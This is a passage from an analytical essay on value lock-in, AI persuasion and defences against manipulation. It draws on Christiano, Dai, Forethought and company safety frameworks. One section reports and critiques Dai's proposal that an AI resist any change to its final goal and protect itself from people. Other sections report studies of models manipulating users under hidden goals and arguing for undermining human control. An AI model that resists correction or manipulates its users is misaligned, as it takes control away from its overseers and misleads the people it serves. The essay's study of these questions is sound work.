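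Penalizing one recommender for changing people's preferences is a much smaller commitment than adopting a constitution nobody can amend. People can still learn from friends, books and other systems, and the recommender's owner can change the penalty's weight in the next update. The commitment would be larger if AI systems taught most children and chose most of what adults read, and all of them used the same strict penalty. Society would then have committed to values early without debating it, and engineers would have chosen the terms. A path-specific objective carries less of this risk because it removes the system's incentive to change people's preferences without rewarding it for keeping them the same.

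## Committing to procedures and agreements instead of values

People who fear that their values will be corrupted could make commitments without freezing their present values. They could commit to a way of making moral decisions, to a division of resources between groups that disagree, or to a rule against making certain promises permanent. The table compares these options with committing to the values themselves.

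| What people commit to | Example | What it protects | What it leaves open | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The content of values | A permanent ban on slavery | The value, even if most people later reject it | Questions the value does not settle | The value may be mistaken |
| A procedure for revising values | A citizens' assembly that reviews moral laws every ten years | People's chance to change their minds together | What they conclude | Someone may manipulate the members |
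| A division of resources or rights | Two countries each keep half of the resources in space | Each side's power to act on its own conclusions | What each side does with its half | One side's values may become corrupt |
| Limits on later commitments | Treaties that expire after 20 years unless renewed | Later people's freedom to reconsider | Almost everything else | Useful long-term promises become harder to make |

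Procedures are attractive because people can often recognise a good next step without knowing where they will end up. A Forethought essay uses the word "viatopia" for a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Its example is a teenager who has little idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep their options open.

Dai doubts that this is so easy with values, and thinks it would take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy itself works, that convinced everyone of the right way to reflect on values. Defending people against AI persuasion may depend on the same breakthrough, which Dai thinks could take decades. Requiring such a breakthrough sets a very high standard. People can see that a debate is unfair when one side controls the microphones, even if they can't describe a perfect debate. A modest procedure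 could rule out clear abuses long before anyone finds the ideal one.

### Letting AI compete while people think

Christiano proposes separating ("decoupling") deliberation from competition. Competition, such as making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars, pushes people to adopt whichever ideologies spread best and to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first. Christiano fears that as AI speeds up competition, people will end up with values that helped them win instead of values they would have chosen.

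In his example, two rivals, Alice and Bob, could stop competing until they had worked out what they wanted, but they would have to halt economic development as well as war, since growth could give one of them an advantage later. MacAskill's long reflection faces a related objection. According to *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, critics argue that making the world safe enough for reflection would already require irreversible decisions that people were supposed to reflect on first, such as those about space settlement and global government.

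Christiano therefore suggests that Alice and Bob let the competition continue without them. Each would have AI systems that earn money, fight if necessary and keep their owner safe. Meanwhile, Alice and Bob would think, talk and change at a comfortable pace. Once Alice knew what she wanted, she would tell her systems to use their resources for it. She would lose almost nothing by staying out of the competition, because her own efforts would add very little to those of her systems.

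This plan works only if AI systems reliably do what their owners intend. If the most competitive systems have goals of their own, Alice may have to build something that ends up competing with her. Her systems also need clear instructions, but one reader of the proposal pointed out that competition keeps producing situations nobody foresaw. If Bob's AI invents a new kind of propaganda and asks whether he approves, he has to work out what he thinks during the competition, which Christiano wanted to avoid.

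People may also have too little time to deliberate. Christiano imagined them deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps a generation, but later said that this might not be realistic. His weakly held best guess was that people would first reach quick agreements to keep those who deliberate slowly from falling far behind.

### When conversation is also competition

Christiano concedes that persuasion is part of both deliberation and competition. Alice needs to talk with Bob because he knows things she does not, and because contact with other people helps her stay sane. But Bob can use their conversations to mislead her, exploit her fears or leave out information that doesn't suit him. Each also has a reason to become smarter quickly to manipulate the other, which could lead them to rely on AI systems they should not trust. Building AI that follows its owner's intentions doesn't solve this,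 since Bob may intend to manipulate Alice.

Two parties could think separately for a long time, but they would not learn from each other, and either might turn hostile while they were apart. Christiano suggests that they could share details of their histories when they meet again. They could also agree early on not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation. One commenter expected that small groups whose members trusted one another could still deliberate, but that mistrust would stop them from sharing what they learned with everyone else.

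Christiano expects this to be messy and doubts that people can fully separate the two activities. His plan would protect Alice's values from war and markets much better than from persuasion by Bob. This is a serious gap, because persuasion is the danger that leads people to consider committing early.

### Thinking without pressure

Competition also normally shifts influence from people who reason badly to people with more accurate views. Christiano imagines a community that reasons so poorly that it keeps getting facts wrong and reaches insane conclusions about what to do with its resources. If AI systems protected those resources, the community could act on its conclusions.

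Dai suspects that good standards of reasoning spread largely through competition, and also worries about people's motives for arguing. People argue partly to show that they are clever or loyal, which helps them gain status, careers and allies. Dai asked what would happen to discussion if AI assistants pursued these things for them. People might argue less, or care less about arguing well. Some of the motive would probably survive, because a machine can't easily earn a friend's admiration for someone else. But that may not help much, since people who want admiration can put loyalty ahead of accuracy.

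Christiano still favours decoupling, though he finds the loss of competitive discipline "scary". He suggests keeping some safer forms of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live, or restricting people temporarily until they reach a high standard of competence. Careful people could also notice which of their choices would make them lose in open competition, and ask whether they still endorse those choices. A monastery, for example, might accept that it would lose to a business. But communities that reason badly are the least likely to do this honestly.

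### An AI that answers to idealised people

Dai has proposed a "hybrid approach" that might work even if living people's values became corrupt. An AI system's final goal would refer to what idealised people would conclude after reflection. These could be emulations of human brains, living together in a familiar and supportive virtual world, safe from outside manipulation. Simulating them would take too much computing power at first, so designers would hint to the AI that it could serve its goal for now by learning from actual people, treating them as a source of evidence rather than the final authority. If actual people's values became corrupt, the AI might by then be capable enough to stop relying on them and work out what the idealised people would want.

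One reader took this to mean that the AI would start ignoring people once they began to contradict one another. Dai answered that the AI should not wait for that, because everyone could become corrupt in the same direction. In Dai's view, it should protect itself from people before it detects any corruption and resist any attempt to change its final goal.

Carlsmith found no neutral way to idealise anyone, so somebody has to choose a procedure, and the AI would then protect that choice from everyone else. Another reader noted that if the model's predictions were inaccurate, the predicted people might make worse decisions than real ones.

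Suppose the designers base the idealised people on volunteers from 2030, and by 2080 nearly everyone wants to give legal rights to digital minds. The AI predicts that the idealised volunteers would refuse. Companies that sell digital companions may have manipulated people into this view, or people may have learned something from living with digital minds that the AI's model leaves out. The AI would overrule them in either case, and they could not correct it, because an AI that accepted their corrections would also accept corrections from corrupt people.

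People also might not accept that their idealised selves knew better. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that many would regard such a self as "an undesirably alien creature". Dai's approach commits the AI to a procedure without fixing the conclusions, but living people who disagreed with those conclusions would be no freer than under a lock-in of values. A milder version could let the AI delay a decision and explain its objection, then leave the choice to people. This would protect less, since a thoroughly corrupt public could wait out the delay and go ahead.

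### Agreements people must make early or never

The balance of power may change while people deliberate. Alice and Bob could talk slowly while their AI systems compete ever faster, and they could learn that Alice has won before they have agreed on anything. Before either knew who would win, both would gladly have promised to treat the loser with respect, but once Alice has won, she has no selfish reason to make that promise. Christiano suggests that they could agree in advance to divide resources according to a careful prediction of what they would have decided if they had never learned the result.

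Tomasik (2013) argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals with different values may both expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) explains why timing matters by comparing such deals to insurance, which a homeowner cannot buy after lightning has struck the house.

In its main example, the United States and China have equal chances of gaining a decisive lead through AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser only 1. Each country cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so the value of its resources is their base-10 logarithm, which is 4 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an equal split would give each country 5,000.

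If one country's chance of winning is *p*, it would accept any deal that gave it more than 10⁴ᵖ units, and its rival would accept any that gave it more than 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after both receive these minimums.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Stronger side's minimum | Weaker side's minimum | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
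| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides would accept an equal split until the stronger side's chance of winning passed about 92%. This result depends heavily on the assumption about orders of magnitude. A government that considered twice the resources twice as good would gain almost nothing from trading a 50% chance of all the resources for a guaranteed half.

Other deals depend on the answers to moral questions. In one of the paper's examples, a certain moral view has a 10% chance of being correct, and Ava thinks resources will do 100 times as much good if it is. Ben values resources equally either way, and each of them will have 50 units. Ben promises Ava all 50 of his if the view proves correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it does not. His expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4, and the good she expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040. The deal fixes how much Ava will be able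 to do if the view proves correct, without fixing her moral views. But someone has to judge whether the view is correct, and Forethought suggests an AI arbiter that both trust. Ava and Ben would then each have a reason to influence the arbiter.

These deals don't help the loser if the winner can ignore them. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short version of the paper, warned that powerful parties have often broken earlier agreements. The full paper suggests that rival powers could grow at the same rate so that neither could win outright, or jointly build a military force controlled by AI systems bound to the deal. It is more hopeful than not that something like this could work. But a jointly built force could also hold both countries to a bad agreement for centuries.

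### Binding people before they are wise enough

Forethought warns that people might make these enormous decisions before they are wise enough. The problem is that they may later realise they reasoned badly even given what they knew at the time, not that someone loses, since every bet has a loser. For example, in the 1990s the Russian government gave all citizens vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about share markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich.

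The paper proposes several safeguards. People might have to show that they understand a deal before signing it, or might be limited to staking, say, 10% of their future resources. A court or a later AI model could cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them. Deals could also cover only who owns resources, not how the owners must use them.

Christiano would rather restrict some binding commitments, mainly to stop people from locking in poor views. This conflicts with Forethought's position less than it seems to, because a government could enforce a promise to share future wealth while forbidding people from having an AI system keep them loyal to their present religion. Someone who makes the promise about wealth can still change their religion.

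Governments could also limit how long commitments last. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions expire, perhaps after 20 years or after a set amount of computation, unless people renew them. It cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States. Negotiations on lasting terms started five years later, and the terms took effect four years after that.

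Expiry dates work less well for deals that depend on nobody knowing who will win. If the agreement between the US and China ended after 20 years, whichever country was stronger by then could demand better terms, and both might spend the 20 years preparing to renegotiate. Short terms make more sense for questions that people do not yet understand, such as what rights AI systems should have.

A rule against permanent commitments has to be lasting itself, as does Paine's principle that every generation must be free. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox". In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that a central power able to limit competition between values could itself cause lock-in. This objection is strongest against a world authority that supervises everyone's values, and weaker against a narrow rule that many separate courts apply, such as refusing to enforce a contract that forbids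 someone to change their mind.

### When an agreement on shares is better

Rivals could try to agree on values instead of on how to divide resources. A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* thought the most valuable early deal would be for the United States and China to build a joint AI aligned to "the good". Whether this is better than dividing resources depends partly on how likely both sides are to change their minds.

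Suppose two alliances have equal chances of controlling the future. With invented numbers, each gives a value of 1 to controlling everything, 0.71 to controlling half and 0 to controlling nothing. Without a deal, each expects 0.5. An equal division gives each 0.71, whatever it later decides to do with its half. Alternatively, they could write a joint creed and devote all resources to it. This would be worth 0.8 to an alliance whose values stayed the same, but only 0.3 to one that changed its mind after further thought. If *r* is the chance that an alliance's values stay the same, the creed is worth

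0.8*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*) = 0.3 + 0.5*r*.

This is more than 0.71 only if *r* is above 82%. If each alliance thinks it has at least a one-in-five chance of changing its mind, both should prefer equal shares.

Dividing resources protects each alliance from the other's power, but the other could still corrupt its values through persuasion. This risk favours the creed, because the alliances would write it before any corruption happened. Suppose *r* is 50%, so the creed is worth 0.55. Suppose also that if an alliance's values become corrupt, its share becomes worthless by the values it would have reached through honest thought. The creed is then better if the chance of corruption is above about 23%.

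Separate shares also work badly when everyone wants the same thing. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses goods that many people value for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose two parties have equal resources, and each values a unit spent on such a project more than half as much as a unit spent on its private projects. Both gain by pooling everything, because each then benefits from twice the resources. With a million parties, valuing the project more than a millionth as much would be enough, but everyone would prefer to let the others fund it. Forethought therefore favours taxes for goods that people vote to fund. This would be less of a problem for two alliances, which could divide their resources first and agree on joint projects later, once they knew what they both wanted.

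A division of resources also needs limits on how each side uses its share. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes how Alice, who doesn't care about animals, could extract resources from Bob, who does, by threatening to mistreat them. Bans on torture and on weapons that could destroy the other side would prevent some of the worst threats. These bans would fix a few values early, but two alliances could accept them without agreeing on much else.

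## Protecting people from manipulation while their values stay open

People who divide the future's resources fairly can still lose their values to a skilled persuader. They could resist manipulation directly and leave their values open, though the closing-window argument assumes that only early commitment can protect them. They could screen what reaches them, restrain AI models, make manipulation expensive to attempt, or ban it.

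### Screening, warnings and delays

Shah hoped that an AI assistant could protect its user by warning that a letter was one-sided before the user read it. Shah accepted that the assistant couldn't help if it was also persuaded by the letter and knew of no counterarguments, but saw little reason to expect that.

Dai asked how anyone would train an assistant to distinguish philosophy written to persuade from sound philosophy that happens to be persuasive. If the assistant can't tell them apart, its warnings are of little use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all letters are manipulative, and that the assistant issues warnings for 95% of the manipulative letters and 90% of the honest ones. A warning then raises the chance that a letter is manipulative from 50% to only about 51%.

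The assistant's counterarguments could also mislead the user, and Dai suggested that friends might stop sharing ideas for fear that it would talk the user into the opposite view. These objections are strong against an assistant that argues, but weaker against one that only checks facts. The most persuasive AI systems tested by Hackenburg and colleagues made many false claims, and people were poor at spotting them. An assistant could correct such claims without taking a side, though it could not stop a persuader who used only true claims.

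Christiano proposed a related defence, in which automated systems read each message before the user does and tell the user its likely effect. He argued that an attacker who picks the message most likely to change someone's mind must predict that person's reaction, and that an equally capable defender can make the same prediction. The defender can then block the message, or explain the mistake the user would probably make after reading it.

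However, the defender can't see the messages that the attacker rejected. Suppose an attacker drafts 20 natural replies at each turn of a conversation about ethics, and always sends the one that pushes the listener most toward a certain creed. Each reply looks ordinary. Over time the defender would notice that they all lean the same way, but an honest friend's replies might lean that way too if the creed were right. Christiano thought this problem arises only when the answer depends on things that other people know but the user and their assistant don't. He compared protecting people from manipulation to computer security, and thought it might be too hard for civilisation to handle, though not especially hard in principle.

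A filter could also model what each of a person's friends would naturally say, and treat surprising remarks as a sign that someone has manipulated the friend. Dai described how, before Dai shared a new moral idea with a friend, Dai's own assistant might warn that the friend's filter would flag the idea as suspicious and could block Dai. People would learn to say what the filters predicted, and moral progress would depend more on those predictions than on anyone's thinking. Small trusted groups can have the same weakness. A friend who knew someone before the influence began may notice a change that the person cannot, but a group that shuts out every member who changes their mind has nearly locked in its values.

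Telling people that an AI will try to persuade them does not make them immune. Participants in the American election experiment knew this, and their support for the AI's candidate still rose by 2 to 3 points. Warning people that an AI is politically biased may work better, since ChatGPT was less persuasive about economics when people thought it was. But in that experiment ChatGPT was correcting mistaken beliefs, so the suspicion made people less receptive to accurate corrections.

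Measurements of how persuasion fades suggest that a delay before a large decision could weaken a chatbot's influence on it. A month's wait would remove about 60% of the shift in political opinion that GPT-4o caused. In the first experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the gap in people's attachment to moral rules shrank by about 40% over two weeks, while the gap in their attention to outcomes shrank by only a quarter. These figures come from people who had stopped talking to the chatbot. Someone who consults a companion chatbot every evening could hear the same case 30 times in a month, so a useful delay would have to include a break from the chatbot.

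### What AI companies promise and test

Google DeepMind has the most specific policy of the three large American developers. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory and treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a model to do harm, so the level does not fit an assistant that corrupts its user's values by accident.

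OpenAI's first framework also had a threshold for persuasion, and treated the risk as critical if a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the category because the company judged that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this unconvincing and argued that OpenAI still had to deal with persuasion, even if much of the response had to come from society. But one AI safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI could reasonably deal with malicious persuasion through its terms of service, partly because the risk is hard to evaluate before release.

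OpenAI brought back harmful manipulation as a risk category in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in Europe and California. It is the only one of the document's four risks without severity tiers. OpenAI prefers to rely on monitoring after release. That may work against coordinated propaganda, which leaves a pattern across many accounts, but it is less likely to catch a slow change in one user's values. Sharma and colleagues could not confirm any such change from individual conversations.

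Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and sabotage by AI systems, but not for persuasion. To help show that models will not commit sabotage, it recommends evidence that they do not tend to deceive or manipulate users. Anthropic covers harmful manipulation in a separate compliance framework, published in December 2025.

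All three companies wrote these policies mainly with disasters in mind. OpenAI's examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, and a gradual change in what millions of people value might never produce such an incident.

Measuring manipulation is also difficult. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, or read cards that favoured one side. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

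In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to, and in 8.8% when it only had a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ detectably in how far they changed people's views on policy, and both changed them more than the cards did. The manipulative instructions did strengthen more people's existing views about investments and lead more people to switch supplements. Training these tactics out of a model would therefore make it more respectful, but not necessarily much less persuasive.

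People in India responded differently from those in the other two countries, so a model that passes in one place may fail in another. The experiments also did not measure lasting values. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind is exploring how to run such tests ethically on deeply held personal beliefs.

### Persuasion on request and unasked

FAR.AI tests whether models try to persuade, regardless of whether they succeed. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), Kowal, Timm and colleagues told models to argue for 600 claims, from the superiority of cake over pie to the merits of kidnapping. A simulated user replied, and another model judged whether each message was an attempt at persuasion. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade the user in about 30% of the most clearly harmful cases.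 GPT-4o refused between 10% and 40% of the time on such topics, but almost never refused after the researchers trained it further on harmful examples.

By February 2026 some newer models had improved. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on clearly harmful topics less than 10% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro complied almost every time, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its rate fell to about 25% when set to reason for longer.

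Companies can evidently train models to refuse, but a new release can undo the progress. The refusals are also narrow. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or undermine human control of AI, and a request to make someone care less about their family might look harmless by comparison. Manipulators can also use models that anyone can download. Begmuratov tested four of these on 100 conspiracy claims, and they attempted persuasion 85% to 100% of the time.

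Refusing requests to persuade doesn't stop a model from persuading people unprompted. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-7B talk with a simulated user who doubted a claim, without instructing the model to persuade. Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more "evil" or sycophantic did not reliably make it argue more, but training it on about 1,000 arguments for harmless positions did, with deceptive arguments removed. The trained model argued for conspiracy theories in 59% of cases, up from 23%, and for clearly harmful acts in 4%, up from none. A company that trains a shopping assistant to persuade could accidentally make it try to persuade people about other things too. However, this is one small model, and larger ones with more safety training may behave differently.

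In a sense, ordinary chatbots persuade all the time. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday requests for information and advice with five models, and used one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the persuasive techniques in all the replies. Gemini labeled at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of popular Reddit comments on the same questions. The most common technique was an appeal to logic. Good advisers should usually give reasons, so these figures are not evidence of constant manipulation, but a filter that flagged every persuasive technique would flag nearly every answer.

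### Making manipulation expensive

Christiano expected that people who wanted someone's attention would often have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm. This could deter an attacker even if defenders caught few attacks and caught them late. Suppose a manipulative message earns its sender $5 on average, and the recipient can later prove harm in 2% of cases. The attack becomes unprofitable if the sender loses more than $250 in each proven case.

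Somebody still has to decide what counts as harm, which is fairly easy when a message leads to a fraudulent purchase but much harder when it leads to a new view of what matters. People whose values have changed may be content and never complain. Deposits would also keep out strangers with good ideas but little money, unless the amount were low enough for most people to afford.

Users could also choose an assistant whose maker earns nothing from influencing them. But competition rewards developers for making what people like, and 55% of participants in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred the sycophantic AI. Competition can also weaken safeguards. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it may consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker protections, because its own release would then add less risk. That makes sense for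 a single company, but if every developer reasoned this way, safeguards would fall to the level of the least careful developer's.

### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems whose subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if people make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Chang and colleagues note that a system can be banned for its effect even if nobody gave it the objective of manipulating people.

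Both bans have applied since February 2025. The European Commission issued guidelines that month, but they do not bind the courts. The guidelines allow persuasion that is open and respects people's autonomy, and they count psychological harm as well as physical and financial harm.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) criticised a draft of the law for protecting behaviour but not preferences, and the final text still refers to behaviour. The paper pointed out that a system could distort what people want today and affect what they do only much later. For example, a companion app might spend two years teaching a man to despise the poor. He might make no harmful decisions in that time, and if he later evicted a struggling tenant, it would be hard to prove that the app was responsible.

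They proposed an explicit ban on systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort preferences. This would close the gap, but their definition of a preference includes any mental process that makes someone like or dislike something. Teachers, preachers and advertisers all change preferences in this sense, and a court would need a baseline to decide which changes were distortions. It would be easier to apply a ban on deception and hidden influence, regardless of what they change or whether they succeed. Akbulut and colleagues similarly treat manipulation as harmful in itself, because it undermines people's reasoning even when it fails to change their minds.

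The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The code lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers should assess, and defines it as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. This definition is broader than Article 5 because it includes beliefs, but it does not mention values. OpenAI, whose governance framework is partly a response to the code, defines the risk as distortion of behaviour alone.

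### If persuasion becomes much stronger

No experiment has tested these defences against a persuader far better than today's models, so the judgments in this table are provisional.

| Defence | Against much stronger persuasion | Good influence it may block |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that argues back | May become a second manipulator | Sound arguments that it can rebut persuasively |
| Assistant that checks facts | Still catches false claims, but not selective true ones | Little |
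| Filter that blocks surprising views | May hold | Most real changes of mind |
| Warnings | Probably weaken, because they rely on the user's own resistance | Corrections from a source the user distrusts |
| Delays | Help only if the influence stops meanwhile | Little, unless the decision is urgent |
| Refusal by AI models | Holds only for models whose makers enforce it | Little, if limited to harmful aims |
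| Deposits and liability | Hold if someone can prove harm | Ideas from people who cannot pay |
| Legal ban on deceptive and hidden methods | Holds if investigators can see the records | Little |

The most promising defences restrict how AI systems may influence people and keep records that others can check. They do not depend on the user's willpower, and they leave people free to change their minds. Filters that block surprising views may protect people just as well, but they do so by keeping people's values much as they are.

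Several partial defences could together make early commitment unnecessary. In the earlier example, waiting was better as long as the risk of corruption stayed below 20%. Suppose the risk without any defence is 40%, and three defences each stop a third of the corruption that gets past the others. The risk then falls to about 12%, so waiting is better. But if all three stop the same third, because one company built the chatbot, the fact-checker and the monitoring system, the risk falls only to about 27%, and committing is better. People therefore have good reason to use an assistant from a different company than the chatbot it checks, and to let outsiders inspect both.

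These defences protect people much less from accidental corruption. An honest assistant that leads its user toward worse values may use no forbidden method, make no false claim and face no complaint. Training penalties might reduce such influence, but they can also restrain a good teacher. A strong enough commitment would stop people from acting on such changes in their values, but it would also stop them from acting on changes like Ruth's, which followed a year of careful, well-informed thought.
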